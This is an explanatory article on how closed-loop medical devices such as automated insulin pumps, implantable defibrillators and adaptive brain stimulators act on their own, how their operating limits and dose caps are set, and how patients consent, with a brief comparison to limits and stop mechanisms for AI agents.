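# Consent and override in closed-loop medical devices, and what they teach about AI agents

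## How the devices measure, decide and act

A closed-loop medical device measures a bodily variable and automatically adjusts treatment in response. In automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, also called artificial pancreases, an algorithm uses readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the insulin a pump delivers to a person with diabetes around the clock. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) detects dangerous fast heart rhythms and stops them by pacing or shock. Adaptive deep brain stimulation (aDBS), the newest of the three, varies the current through electrodes in the brain, so far mainly to treat Parkinson's disease. All three act even when the patient is asleep, busy or unconscious, and nobody approves the individual dose, shock or change of current beforehand.

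In the older, open-loop arrangement, a clinician chooses the settings, the device runs on them continuously, and the patient returns to the clinic to report how it went. Marks, Piper and colleagues, in *Challenges and Opportunities for Physiologically Controlled Therapy in Neural Systems*, describe this as having a clinician in the loop, because feedback reaches the treatment slowly and through a person. A closed-loop device makes the corrections itself, which shortens the delay from weeks to minutes or less.

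### The loop and its official definition

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) sets out the standard definition. A closed-loop device "automatically adjusts or maintains a physiologic variable" by delivering or removing energy or a substance, using feedback from a sensor on the patient. The loop has four parts. The sensor estimates the variable, such as glucose. The control algorithm compares the estimate with a target and calculates a response. The actuator, such as a pump, delivers that response. The fourth part is the patient, whose body reacts and so changes the next reading.

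The patient is also the part of the loop that engineers know least about. The same dose has different effects in different people, and in the same person on different days. Delay makes this worse, because if treatment works slowly, a controller that reacts only to the current reading will keep adding treatment and the variable will swing past the target. Marks and colleagues list this kind of instability among the risks of closing the loop.

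The FDA's guidance does not bind manufacturers. The word "should" in it means a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the underlying law. The binding quality rules behind it changed in February 2026, so the agency now tells manufacturers to check those as well. The guidance lists insulin systems among its examples, along with ventilators and anaesthesia machines, and makes no recommendations specific to machine learning. For implants, the FDA says only that elements of the guidance may apply and that issues such as long-term use may need separate treatment. It names neurostimulators and pacemakers there but not defibrillators. The guidance therefore clearly covers AID and partly covers aDBS. An ICD fits the definition rather loosely, because it interrupts an emergency instead of holding a variable steady.

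### One cycle of an insulin system

In July 2026, the Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists (ADCES, 2026) compared the five main AID algorithms used in the United States. All five adjust background ("basal") insulin every five minutes. Control-IQ, for example, which runs on the t:slim X2 and Mobi pumps, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead at each cycle and adjusts the programmed basal rate to keep the prediction between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL. If the prediction exceeds 180 mg/dL, the algorithm can add a larger correction dose, at most once an hour.

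Suppose the sensor reads 150 mg/dL and glucose is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute. A straight-line projection over 30 minutes gives 150 + (2 × 30) = 210, so the pump would deliver a correction even though the current reading is unremarkable. The real calculation also accounts for insulin on board, meaning insulin already delivered that has not yet had its full effect. Injected insulin keeps lowering glucose for hours, and if enough of it is still active, the prediction could fall below 180 and the pump would not deliver a correction. The pump repeats this cycle five minutes later.

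Other systems look further ahead, Omnipod 5 by an hour and twiist by six. The mathematics differs too. According to Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, the MiniMed 780G uses proportional-integral-derivative control, while Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 use model predictive control. In its textbook form the first computes

u(t) = K₁·e(t) + K₂·∫e(t)dt + K₃·de(t)/dt

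where u is the insulin rate, e is measured glucose minus the target, and the three constants weight the size of the error, its accumulated history and its speed of change. Model predictive control runs possible doses through a model of the patient, picks the sequence with the best predicted result, delivers only the first step and recalculates at the next reading.

Meals are the main difficulty because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it, so the wearer has to tell the system about them. Galeano and colleagues found that every current system needs the carbohydrate content entered by hand except the iLet Bionic Pancreas, whose wearer reports only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller. But Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, a podcast for clinicians, discussed a first trial of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm in 24 adults, with early signs that it can hold glucose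 targets without meal announcements.

There is good evidence that the automation helps. Galeano and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials in which AID users spent 10.66 percentage points more of their time with their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL than people without automation, or about two and a half hours more a day. They had no significant increase in severe low glucose or in ketoacidosis, the acid build-up that follows a lack of insulin. In one trial of 82 people aged 65 and over, participants kept the automated mode running more than 95% of the time.

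### One cycle of a defibrillator

An ICD mostly just measures. In the common design, a wire in the right ventricle picks up the electrical signal of each heartbeat, and the device times the gap between beats. At 200 beats a minute, the gap is 300 milliseconds. If the clinician has set the device to treat rhythms above 188 beats a minute, it counts any gap shorter than about 320 milliseconds as fast.

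The device counts fast beats because a single one is not enough to indicate a dangerous rhythm. If it requires 30, a rhythm of 200 beats a minute reaches the count in 9 seconds. Further tests of timing and signal shape help distinguish a dangerous rhythm in the ventricles from a fast but less dangerous one that starts in the upper chambers. If these tests fail, or if a damaged wire produces electrical noise that resembles heartbeats, the patient may get an inappropriate shock, meaning one given when no dangerous ventricular rhythm is present.

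Treatment often starts with pacing, a short burst of small pulses slightly faster than the heart's own rhythm, which can break the electrical circuit sustaining that rhythm. Many patients feel little or nothing. If the rhythm persists, the device charges a capacitor for several seconds, usually checks the rhythm again, and delivers a shock of up to roughly 40 joules. In ventricular fibrillation, where the ventricles quiver and pump almost no blood, pacing rarely works, so the device moves to the shock with little or no delay to try pacing first. After the shock, it measures the rhythm again and repeats the treatment if the rhythm has not stopped. Clinicians choose how many beats the device should wait before treating, and that choice has large consequences.

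### One cycle of a brain stimulator

In aDBS the same implanted electrodes deliver current and record the brain's electrical activity. The usual control signal is power in the beta band, roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second, which tends to rise when a person with Parkinson's disease is stiff and slow and to fall when medication or stimulation is working. ADAPT-PD, the main trial of Medtronic's system, used a slightly wider band and accepted peaks as small as 1.2 millionths of a volt. Clinicians found a usable peak in 56 of 66 patients who were on medication (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024, *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*).

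The device then follows one of two rules. With a single threshold, the current rises to an upper limit when the signal is above the threshold and drops to a lower limit when it is below, and each ramp takes 250 milliseconds. With two thresholds, the current rises in small steps when the signal is above the upper threshold, stays constant when it is between the two, and falls when it is below the lower one. This rule is much slower, taking 2.5 minutes for an increase and 5 minutes for a decrease, because its designers meant it to follow the wearing on and off of medication. In the participant whose recordings Stanslaski and colleagues show, beta power fell during sleep at night, and the current fell with it.

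Heartbeats and movement also produce electrical signals, some of which fall in the beta band. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, warn that these signals can wrongly trigger or suppress stimulation and that current devices' built-in safeguards do not handle them well. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients on the commercial system, lists wrong adjustments caused by such artefacts among its programming problems. Six of the eight patients still chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

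The evidence that aDBS beats constant stimulation is weaker than the evidence for AID. In Medtronic's *BrainSense™ Adaptive DBS (aDBS) ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview*, patients had 1.3 more hours of good movement a day on the two-threshold rule than on constant stimulation, and 0.6 more on the single threshold. But the comparison was neither blinded nor randomised, and Medtronic states that it cannot conclude superiority. Koeglsperger and colleagues estimate that a gain of about an hour is near the smallest that patients would notice as worthwhile. Even so, 44 of the 45 people who completed the evaluation phase kept the adaptive mode.

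### What each device can get wrong

| | AID system | ICD | aDBS system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | A new decision every 5 minutes; insulin then works over hours | Seconds to tens of seconds | 250 milliseconds, or 2.5 to 5 minutes, depending on the rule |
| Harm from acting wrongly | Too much insulin: low glucose, with confusion, seizure or coma in severe cases | A painful, frightening shock; rarely, a new dangerous rhythm | Too much current: involuntary movements, slurred speech, tingling |
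| Harm from failing to act | High glucose; ketoacidosis if insulin stops for hours | Death within minutes if the rhythm is ventricular fibrillation | Return of stiffness, slowness and tremor |
| Reversibility | Poor: the pump can only stop adding insulin, and the wearer can eat sugar | None for a delivered shock | Good: the current can change back, and most effects fade |
| Is the patient likely to be conscious? | Yes by day; asleep for about a third of the cycles | Often not in fibrillation; often yes in slower rhythms and inappropriate shocks | Yes by day, but often unaware of the change |

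The patient cannot approve each action in any of these columns, for reasons that differ by device. A person in ventricular fibrillation usually faints within about ten seconds, around the time the ICD finishes counting. A person with aDBS may be wide awake and have minutes to spare, but cannot feel beta power and so has no basis for a decision. The AID wearer can see the glucose reading on a phone, but there are too many decisions to approve, since a five-minute cycle produces 288 a day, 96 of them during eight hours of sleep.

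How reversible a device's error is depends partly on the patient, who has to correct it while allowing for the device's own correction. For mild low glucose, ADCES recommends 5 to 10 grams of carbohydrate instead of the traditional 15, since the algorithm will already have cut the insulin and a full portion may send glucose too high.

### Which systems are on the market in late 2026

The AID systems that ADCES compared in July are the MiniMed 780G, Omnipod 5, twiist, iLet and the two Control-IQ pumps. MiniMed launched another, the app-controlled MiniMed Flex, in the US on 17 June (MiniMed, 2026). In October twiist gained clearance for type 2 diabetes. By November the FDA had also cleared the MiniMed Fit, a tubeless pump that holds 300 units of insulin and stays on for up to seven days (Bellini, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*). Clearance allows the pump to be sold, but patients may not be able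 to get it yet. Omnipod 6 is due in 2027. Galeano and colleagues also count CamAPS FX and DBLG1 among the commercial systems.

Far fewer aDBS systems exist. Medtronic obtained its CE mark, which allows sale in Europe, in January 2025 and FDA approval soon afterwards. Fierce Biotech's *DBS startup Newronika nets European approval for adaptive Parkinson's therapy* reported that Medtronic could activate the therapy the same day in people who already had its implant, essentially as a software update, and that more than 40,000 patients might be eligible. The Italian company Newronika (2026) announced a CE mark for the latest version of its system on 14 July 2026. Medical Device Developments' *Newronika's aDBS system secures CE mark with cloud data integration* called this the first European approval of its kind, but Medtronic's came earlier. In the US, Newronika's system remains investigational,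 and the first participant in its pivotal trial received an implant in September. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* notes that Parkinson's disease is still the only condition for which the FDA has approved aDBS.

### Who decides what

Usually, the manufacturer writes the algorithm, the clinician chooses the settings, the patient supplies daily inputs, and the device selects each action. aDBS follows this division closely. Medtronic fixes the two rules, the clinician picks one and sets its thresholds and the minimum and maximum current, and the device selects a current within that range. An ICD patient supplies almost no daily inputs.

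Insulin systems divide the work differently. Control-IQ and twiist start from programmed basal rates, so a clinician who changes those rates changes what the automation delivers. The iLet has no programmed basal rates. Its user enters a body weight and picks one of three glucose targets, the algorithm works out the rest, and the user cannot give a manual dose. On the 780G, the wearer enters carbohydrates but cannot change the dose the pump suggests. Systems that require less input from the patient usually leave more decisions to the manufacturer's engineers, who have never met the patient.

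The people who remain in the loop also supervise less effectively than this division implies. The FDA's list of automation hazards includes complacency, in which people check a technology less often as they come to trust it, and skill degradation, in which people lose the ability to make a decision that a machine has been making for years.

The patient is the principal, the person on whose behalf the device acts. Since principals cannot approve actions one at a time, they give standing consent, which is agreement in advance to a class of later actions. That class is set by the device's operating limits, the bounds on dose, energy, rate or target within which it may act on its own. An override is a human action that stops, changes or replaces what the device would otherwise do. Pausing insulin on the iLet is an override, but announcing a meal is not, because the algorithm needs that input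 to work normally. When a device detects a fault and stops automatic control, it switches to a simpler state called its fallback mode.

People who use AI agents have a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little or no step-by-step instruction. Someone who asks one to arrange a trip or repair software is its principal. The agent may then read messages, edit files and spend money faster than the principal can follow, often while the principal is doing something else. The principal may also lack the knowledge to judge a step, much as a patient cannot judge beta power. Approving every step would remove most of the reason for using an agent, and a user who has already approved hundreds of steps has probably stopped reading them. So the user, like the patient, has to agree beforehand to a class of actions, set limits on it and keep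 some way of stopping the agent. That class is much harder to describe for an agent than for an insulin algorithm, which chooses an amount of one drug, because an agent with access to a computer can do most of what its user could do there.

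## Setting the limits within which the device may act alone

Whoever sets a device's operating limits decides what the patient's standing consent covers. Setting them is hard because the same limit applies to mistaken doses and necessary ones. A maximum dose low enough to make a sensor fault harmless will also withhold insulin on days when the patient needs a lot of it.

### The kinds of limit

The FDA suggests four kinds of constraint, though some devices will not need all of them:

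- Upper and lower bounds on the amount delivered. The lower bound is sometimes the vital one: a machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the share in ordinary air.
- A bound on the total delivered over time, including whatever the body has not yet responded to. With only a maximum single dose, a pump could give that dose repeatedly before the first one took effect.
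- A bound on how fast delivery may change, since abrupt changes can make glucose or blood pressure swing back and forth around the target.
- A permitted overshoot and undershoot, meaning how far the variable may pass its target before settling. Software can enforce a maximum dose directly, but it can only influence where glucose ends up, so engineers have to check the overshoot by testing.

The FDA also recommends a warning when a device nears its safe limits, or when it has delivered its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its goal. In the second case, an insulin pump's maximum may be too low, or the insulin may not be reaching the body, which a higher maximum would not fix. In the main trial of Control-IQ, which followed 168 people for six months, the only case of ketoacidosis came from a failed infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin under the skin, according to an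 FDA decision document republished by the consultancy Innolitics.

Every limit that users can adjust adds to the testing. The FDA suggests that manufacturers show a device meets its specifications across all combinations of its adjustable settings, and five settings with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations. Simulation can cover many of these, but manufacturers still have a reason to offer users few choices.

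### Who may change an insulin system's limits

Control-IQ+, the current version of Tandem's algorithm, has fixed target ranges. According to the clearance summary from Innolitics (2025), the normal range is 112.5–160 mg/dL, and the user can change it only to 112.5–120 for sleep or 140–160 for exercise.

A patient who cannot lower the glucose target can still make the system more aggressive by changing the dose settings in their profile. These include the basal rates, which can be as high as 15 units an hour, and the correction factor, which is the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers that patient's glucose. If the correction factor is set to 40 mg/dL instead of 50, the algorithm assumes that each unit does less and gives a larger correction for the same reading.

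Tidepool Loop, which began as a do-it-yourself project and is now the algorithm in the twiist pump, gives the user much more control than Control-IQ does. According to Innolitics' *Tidepool Loop* (2023), the user can set a correction range anywhere between 87 and 180 mg/dL, with different ranges for different times of day. The user also sets a maximum basal rate, a maximum single dose and a glucose safety limit between 67 and 110 mg/dL. If Loop predicts that glucose will fall below the safety limit, it stops basal insulin. Users work out these settings with a clinician, within limits set by the manufacturer. In the version the FDA cleared in 2023, the user also had to confirm every correction dose, whereas Control-IQ delivers corrections automatically.

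According to Innolitics' *iLet Dosing Decision Software* (2023), the iLet's user sets only a body weight and a target, with the option of a different target for sleep. Having so few settings gives the user less to get wrong, but also less to adjust if the algorithm's doses don't suit them.

| System | Glucose target (mg/dL) | What the user may change |
|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ+ | 112.5–160 | Switch to the sleep or exercise range |
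| iLet | 110, 120 or 130 | Pick one, and optionally another for sleep |
| MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120 | Pick one, or use 150 for up to 24 hours |
| CamAPS FX | 80–200 | Choose a target within the range |
| Tidepool Loop | Any range within 87–180 | Set the range, the safety limit and the maximum doses |

The 780G's figures come from the February 2026 clearance of its algorithm, also on Innolitics. The figures for CamAPS FX come from Close Concerns' *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ receives CE-Mark for T2D as well as T1D during pregnancy*. Omnipod 5 has a temporary mode much like the 780G's. According to the FDA, Omnipod 5's mode raises the target to 150 mg/dL for up to 24 hours, for times such as exercise when insulin has a stronger effect.

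### What a dose cap saves and what it costs

A target does not limit the dose by itself, because the dose also depends on the sensor reading and on the insulin already in the body. In its review of one pump, the FDA lists the inputs to the calculator that suggests doses: the glucose value, the target, the patient's insulin sensitivity, the insulin on board and any carbohydrate eaten. Leaving food aside, the usual calculation is

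correction dose = (glucose − target) ÷ (fall in glucose per unit) − insulin on board

Suppose the sensor reads 250 mg/dL, the target is 110, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, and 1.5 units are still active. The correction is (250 − 110) ÷ 50 − 1.5 = 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3 units.

Subtracting insulin on board already limits the total. The first dose of 1.3 units brings insulin on board to 2.8 units, so the next calculation gives zero. Without the subtraction, the pump would calculate another 2.8 units every five minutes until the reading fell, for a total of 33.6 units if that took an hour.

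Now suppose the sensor reads 100 mg/dL too high, so the true glucose is 150. With the true value, the formula gives (150 − 110) ÷ 50 − 1.5 = −0.7, so the patient already has more insulin than necessary and should get no more. But the pump calculates from the reading of 250 and delivers 1.3 units. The 2.8 units now active would lower glucose by 140, from 150 to 10 mg/dL. Real bodies do not follow the formula exactly, and the liver releases some glucose as the level drops, but the patient would still be in serious danger.

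A cap of 0.5 units on the correction changes both outcomes:

| Correction dose | Final glucose if the reading of 250 is right | Final glucose if the true value is 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 175 | 75 |
| 0.5 units (cap) | 150 | 50 |
| 0.78 units (60% of the calculated dose) | 136 | 36 |
| 1.3 units (full dose) | 110 | 10 |

In either case, the cap reduces the insulin dose by 0.8 units, which leaves the patient's glucose 40 mg/dL higher. If the reading is right, the patient ends up at 150 instead of 110, still inside the usual range of 70–180. A wrong reading leaves the patient at 50 instead of 10. A glucose of 50 is a serious low, but many people can still treat it by eating sugar.

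The 60% row is roughly what Control-IQ+ does. Dexcom's *Connect with the Tandem Mobi system* explains that the algorithm calculates each automatic correction towards a target of 110 mg/dL and delivers 60% of it. Because this reduces the dose proportionally without capping it, a larger sensor error still produces a larger dose. If the reading in the example were 350 mg/dL, the calculated correction would be 3.3 units and the pump would give 1.98, while the cap would limit the dose to 0.5.

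A cap on single doses does little if the pump can dose again five minutes later. A pump limited to 0.5 units per dose could still deliver 1.3 units within ten minutes by giving 0.5, another 0.5, and then 0.3. The cap therefore has to apply over a longer period, as Control-IQ's limit of one automatic correction an hour does.

But an hourly cap can delay insulin that the patient needs. With a true glucose of 350 and no insulin on board, the correction is (350 − 110) ÷ 50 = 4.8 units. At 0.5 units an hour, the tenth and last dose would come nine hours after the first. Higher basal delivery would make up some of the difference, but a cap that suits a modest error is too tight for a patient who has eaten a large meal and forgotten to announce it.

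The example also shows why limits on glucose cannot replace limits on insulin. When the true value has fallen to 50, the faulty sensor reads 150, so no low-glucose alarm sounds. Tidepool Loop's safety limit would not help either, because Loop's prediction starts from the same faulty reading. A limit on insulin still works when the glucose reading is wrong. Such errors do occur. Innolitics lists a warning against using the iLet with hydroxyurea, a drug for some blood disorders and cancers, because the drug can falsely raise sensor readings, leading to missed alerts and too much insulin.

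### Tuning a brain stimulator

In aDBS the clinician must set the minimum and maximum current, as well as thresholds on beta power that separate symptoms from ordinary brain activity. Medtronic's *Scientific compendium BrainSense Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* explains that the single-threshold rule, the faster of the two rules, should respond to the long, strong rises in beta power that accompany symptoms but not to the short rises of normal brain activity.

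Neither the thresholds nor the current limits have good defaults. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues describe how clinicians set them for eight patients in Berlin, all of whom used the dual-threshold rule. The patients first spent about two weeks at home on constant stimulation while the implant recorded beta power. The clinicians then set the lower threshold at the 25th percentile of the daytime values and the upper one at the 75th, as the manufacturer advises. If beta power followed the same pattern afterward, it would spend a quarter of the day above the upper threshold, which raises the current, and a quarter below the lower one, which reduces it. The clinicians set the current limits at the lowest amplitude that worked and the highest that the patient could tolerate.

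These first settings often failed. At the first follow-up visit, stimulation in 6 of the 16 brain hemispheres was stuck at its minimum or maximum, so it was not adapting. In one patient, beta power on the right side rarely fell below the lower threshold, so the current stayed at its maximum for most of the day until the clinicians raised the lower threshold from 110 to 250 and the upper one from 270 to 500. The final upper thresholds ranged from 225 in one patient to 3,160 in another. Short recordings in the clinic were a poor guide to beta power at home, and in three hemispheres the signal drifted over several days, so thresholds that had worked stopped working.

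The current limits needed correcting too. The clinicians tested patients while their medication was working and set the minimum too low in four of the eight. A current that is enough with medication may be too little once the medication wears off. The patient with the stuck right side had tremor whenever the current on the left dropped to its minimum of 2.2 milliamps, especially before the next dose of medication. Raising the minimum to 2.4 milliamps improved control. Across the study, too little current brought back stiffness and slowness during the day or painful muscle contractions at night, while too much worsened involuntary movements and speech.

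The maximum current also guards against a faulty signal, much as the cap on insulin does. If noise from involuntary movements makes the current rise, the extra current can cause more movement and more noise. In one patient whose walking produced false signals, Busch and colleagues lowered the maximum current, took the signal only from the less affected side of the brain, and made the device wait 3.6 seconds before responding to a rise. The lower maximum reduced the harm the noise could do, though none of these changes removed the noise.

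The clinicians finally allowed only a narrow range. Among patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation at the same electrode contact, the current could vary on average between 1.71 and 2.28 milliamps, compared with a constant 2.04 before. Reaching satisfactory settings, or giving up, took an average of 7.8 visits. One patient with only minor complaints went back to constant stimulation because the visits were too much trouble for the likely benefit. Average well-being rose from 5.92 to 6.73 on a nine-point scale, but the patients knew which mode they were on and had received much extra attention, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the stimulation.

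### A checking layer between the algorithm and the pump

Limits can fail along with the algorithm if both depend on the same faulty software. Innolitics records that in Control-IQ's main trial, a software problem made pumps suspend basal insulin and deliver corrections when they should not have. Several participants' pumps delivered too much insulin, without reported harm, and the investigators paused the study to fix the fault.

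In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues put the limit in software that is separate from the dosing algorithm and much simpler. Users can choose any algorithm, including a neural network that nobody can fully inspect, and the design allows for the algorithm being wrong or even malicious. The code that restricts the dose is 25 lines long, short enough for the team to prove mathematically that it does what they specified. By their count, the core dosing function of OpenAPS, a popular open-source system, has 1,192 lines and 90 branching statements.

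Every five minutes, the untrusted algorithm and a simple "safe" one each calculate an insulin rate for the next half hour. The safe one reacts only to measured glucose and past insulin and does not try to predict meals. The checking layer then adds up how much more insulin the untrusted algorithm has given over the past three hours than the safe one would have. If the difference is within a set bound, the pump follows the untrusted algorithm. Otherwise, the layer cuts the dose to keep the difference within that bound.

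The algorithm may deliver up to three hours' worth of the patient's basal insulin in advance. The reasoning is that all correct algorithms give about the same total insulin over a full cycle of digestion and differ only in timing, so an algorithm that predicts a meal is giving insulin early that it would otherwise give later. For a patient who needs 0.8 units of basal insulin an hour, the limit is 2.4 units. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, 2.4 units would lower it by 120 mg/dL. If the predicted meal never comes, the pump can withhold basal insulin for three hours, and the glucose that the body keeps producing will use up the excess.

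Venugopalan and colleagues tested this on 21 simulated patients. With a good predictive algorithm and no check, the patients' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 88.44% of the time. When the researchers multiplied the algorithm's doses by ten, glucose was below that range the entire time, which would have killed real patients. With the check in place, the same overdosing left glucose in range 78.22% of the time. When the algorithm was good, the check lowered time in range only slightly, from 88.44% to 86.84%, while using the safe algorithm alone would have lowered it to 82.48%. The researchers concentrated on extreme attacks, though, so the results are less informative about an algorithm that is wrong by a small amount for a long time.

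The check does not protect against a bad sensor. Both algorithms use the same readings, and the proofs assume that the sensor is off by no more than 10%, so a sensor that read 250 mg/dL when glucose was really 150 would mislead both. GlucOS has a second safeguard, which stops insulin if glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL further in half an hour than the delivered insulin should explain. This catches changes in the patient, such as exercise. But it compares one reading with another, so a constant sensor error would largely cancel out.

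Seven people have used GlucOS in daily life, but only one, whom the paper calls Bob, used it to deliver insulin. The other six were students who used only its warnings of approaching low glucose. Over two months, their time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the dose limit. Bob started with the safe algorithm in November 2023 and moved to a neural network in January 2024. In the one week of reported results, his time in range was 97.2%, up from 96.3% on the safe algorithm, and he had no low glucose.

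During that week, nobody was attacking the system, yet the pump followed the safe algorithm's command 27.1% of the time because the neural network had used up its allowance. The two algorithms agreed 33.0% of the time, and the neural network decided the rest. One person's week is very little evidence, and Bob had excellent control beforehand. By July 2025 he had replaced the neural network with a rule-based algorithm, which the design allows without changes to the safety check.

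### Tight limits and undertreatment

How tight a limit should be depends on which error does more harm. Too much insulin can kill within hours, while too little usually takes days to do so, so it makes sense to accept somewhat more high glucose to prevent severe lows. In adaptive deep brain stimulation (aDBS), the harms of too much and too little current are closer in severity and mostly reversible, so clinicians can find the right limits by trial and error over several visits. They could not responsibly set an insulin maximum this way, because raising it too far could cause a seizure.

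A limit should also fit the patient's size. A 0.5-unit correction is 1% of the daily insulin for an adult who uses 50 units a day, but 5% for a child who uses 10. Users must enter their body weight and total daily insulin before Control-IQ+ starts. The original version required patients to use at least 10 units a day and weigh at least 55 pounds, because Tandem had found that the system might not be safe in smaller patients. Those minimums protected small children from overdoses by keeping them off the system. Control-IQ+ is now available from the age of two.

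The study behind Tidepool Loop gives some idea of how much benefit users lose under moderate limits. It followed people using the do-it-yourself version, which allowed settings outside the ranges that Tidepool later imposed. Innolitics reports separate results for 175 participants aged six and over who had kept within those ranges at least 90% of the time. Their average time in range rose from 62% to 70% over six months. Among all new users, including those with settings outside the ranges, it rose from 67% to 73%. The groups overlap and nobody assigned the settings at random, but there is no sign that staying within the ranges prevented people from improving. The FDA was less sure about safety. It found the study too small to compare rates of severe low glucose and ketoacidosis, and the participants whiter, richer and better educated than the people who would use the product. It therefore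 planned to order a further study after launch.

Pregnancy is a harder test for fixed targets because doctors want glucose lower than usual. Tandem Diabetes Care (2026) announced in April that the FDA had cleared Control-IQ+ for pregnant women with type 1 diabetes. Its range still goes up to 160 mg/dL, while the usual goal in pregnancy is to stay below 140. Even so, Close Concerns reports that after women started on Control-IQ, their median time in the pregnancy range rose from about 55% to nearly 70%. A fixed target designed for other patients can evidently still help, but these figures don't show whether a lower one would have helped more.

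Some manufacturers have loosened their limits as they gained experience. Insulet added a lower target of 100 mg/dL to Omnipod 5 and, according to Innolitics, supported the change with a trial on 125 virtual patients that it submitted to the FDA, with no new clinical study. Simulation is a reasonable way to check for dangerously low glucose before exposing anyone to it. But the simulators available to Venugopalan and colleagues could not represent a change in the patient's physiology, such as the one caused by exercise. A lower target leaves less room for such changes.

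## Obtaining consent to treatment the device will decide later

Operating limits settle what a device may do on its own, and the patient then has to agree to treatment within them. Someone who agrees to have a gallbladder removed is consenting to one operation, on a known date, that the surgeon can describe beforehand. Implanting a defibrillator is also an operation of this kind, but the patient is accepting every shock the device may deliver over the following years as well. Nobody can say when those shocks will come, how many there will be, or whether all of them will be necessary.

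With aDBS, the treatment keeps changing. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) quotes one researcher who said it was "almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point" and wondered whether patients can really consent to that. Patients cannot consent to each change, but they can give standing consent to a policy, a rule for acting within stated limits that stays in force until somebody changes it. A clinician may later reprogram the thresholds, or the manufacturer may update the software, so the policy in force after a few years may not be the one the patient agreed to.

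### What the patient has to understand

A patient deciding whether to accept such a policy needs answers to six questions:

- What triggers an action? For an ICD it is a run of fast heartbeats, which a less dangerous rhythm can also produce.
- How often does it act wrongly? Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, cite observational studies in which up to 13% of ICD patients received unnecessary shocks. That is a share of patients, not of shocks, and it varies with the device's settings.
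- What does it feel like? An ICD shock hurts. An aDBS patient may feel nothing when the current changes, or may notice tingling or slurred speech if it goes too high.
- What can the patient override? A person using an insulin system can pause it. An ICD patient ordinarily has no way to stop a shock.
- What does the device record, and who sees it? Many heart implants send data to the clinic from the patient's home. Australian patients interviewed for *Barriers and Enablers to Routine Clinical Implementation of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Device* left hospital with a poor understanding of this remote monitoring.
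- How can the treatment end? Clinicians can switch off an ICD's shocks, or return an aDBS patient to constant stimulation, without surgery. Taking out the hardware requires another operation.

A surgeon can answer most questions about an operation from experience of similar ones. With a closed-loop device, some answers depend on settings the clinician has not yet chosen, and the second question can be answered only with statistics.

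### What ICD patients understand at implantation

Most of the evidence on how well patients understand these answers comes from ICDs. Many people receive one for primary prevention, meaning they have never had a dangerous rhythm but are at risk of one. According to *Experiences Implementing a Suite of Decision Aids for Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2022), the US Medicare programme requires doctors to document that they made the decision jointly with such patients. Doctors can use a decision aid, which is a booklet, video or website that sets out the options. The University of Colorado's *ICD Decision Aid* (2021) makes it clear that a reasonable person may refuse by presenting two patients side by side. One would accept shocks and do anything to live longer. The other has had a good life, hopes to die asleep and wants neither the surgery nor the shocks.

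*The Dutch Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillator Decision Aid in Clinical Practice* (Yilmaz, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether an online aid improved these decisions. The trial enrolled 150 patients at six Dutch hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Every hospital began with its ordinary counselling and added the aid on a randomly assigned date. Patients were content with or without the aid. They rated their involvement in the decision at a median of 39 out of 45 without the aid and 40 with it. Their median doubt about the decision was 16.4 without the aid and 12.5 with it, on a 100-point scale where anything up to 25 counts as no conflict.

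Their knowledge was much worse. The researchers asked four questions about the implant and its risks, and 54% of patients with ordinary counselling got at least two right, compared with 60% of those in the decision-aid phase. The difference could easily be chance. Overall, 63 of the 150 patients got at most one right. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that such patients may be "unconsciously uninformed", meaning that they feel no doubt because they do not know what they are missing. If that is right, a patient's confidence and a high satisfaction score are both poor evidence of informed consent.

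The trial provides weaker evidence on whether decision aids work. Only 65 of the 96 patients in the decision-aid phase logged in, and their median time online was 16 minutes. Yilmaz and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Only two patients declined an ICD, both before the aid was introduced, and the researchers concede that the aid may not have made clear enough that declining can be medically reasonable. Patients who already had an ICD and were due for a replacement scored better than those getting their first, but many still missed basic questions.

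Other studies show that patients can misjudge how much an ICD helps. In *Attitudes of older adults with serious competing health risks*, a pilot study of people who already had ICDs, nearly half expected the device to save more than 50 lives per 100 patients over five years. SCD-HeFT, a large trial of preventive ICDs in heart failure, found a gain of about 7 per 100. Seven participants in the pilot study who had never had a shock believed that the ICD had saved their life. One or two may have been right, since pacing can end a dangerous rhythm without a shock, but they could have known this only from the device's records. Yilmaz and colleagues cite research that found the opposite error, in which people who had refused a preventive ICD had not fully understood how much it might extend their lives.

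Teaching patients more does not necessarily change what they decide. A randomised trial, *Facilitating Shared Decision Making among Black Patients*, tested a video because Black patients in the US refuse ICDs more often. Those who saw it knew more but were no more likely to agree to the implant. That result is acceptable if the purpose is informed consent rather than more implants, because the patients who refused did so with better information.

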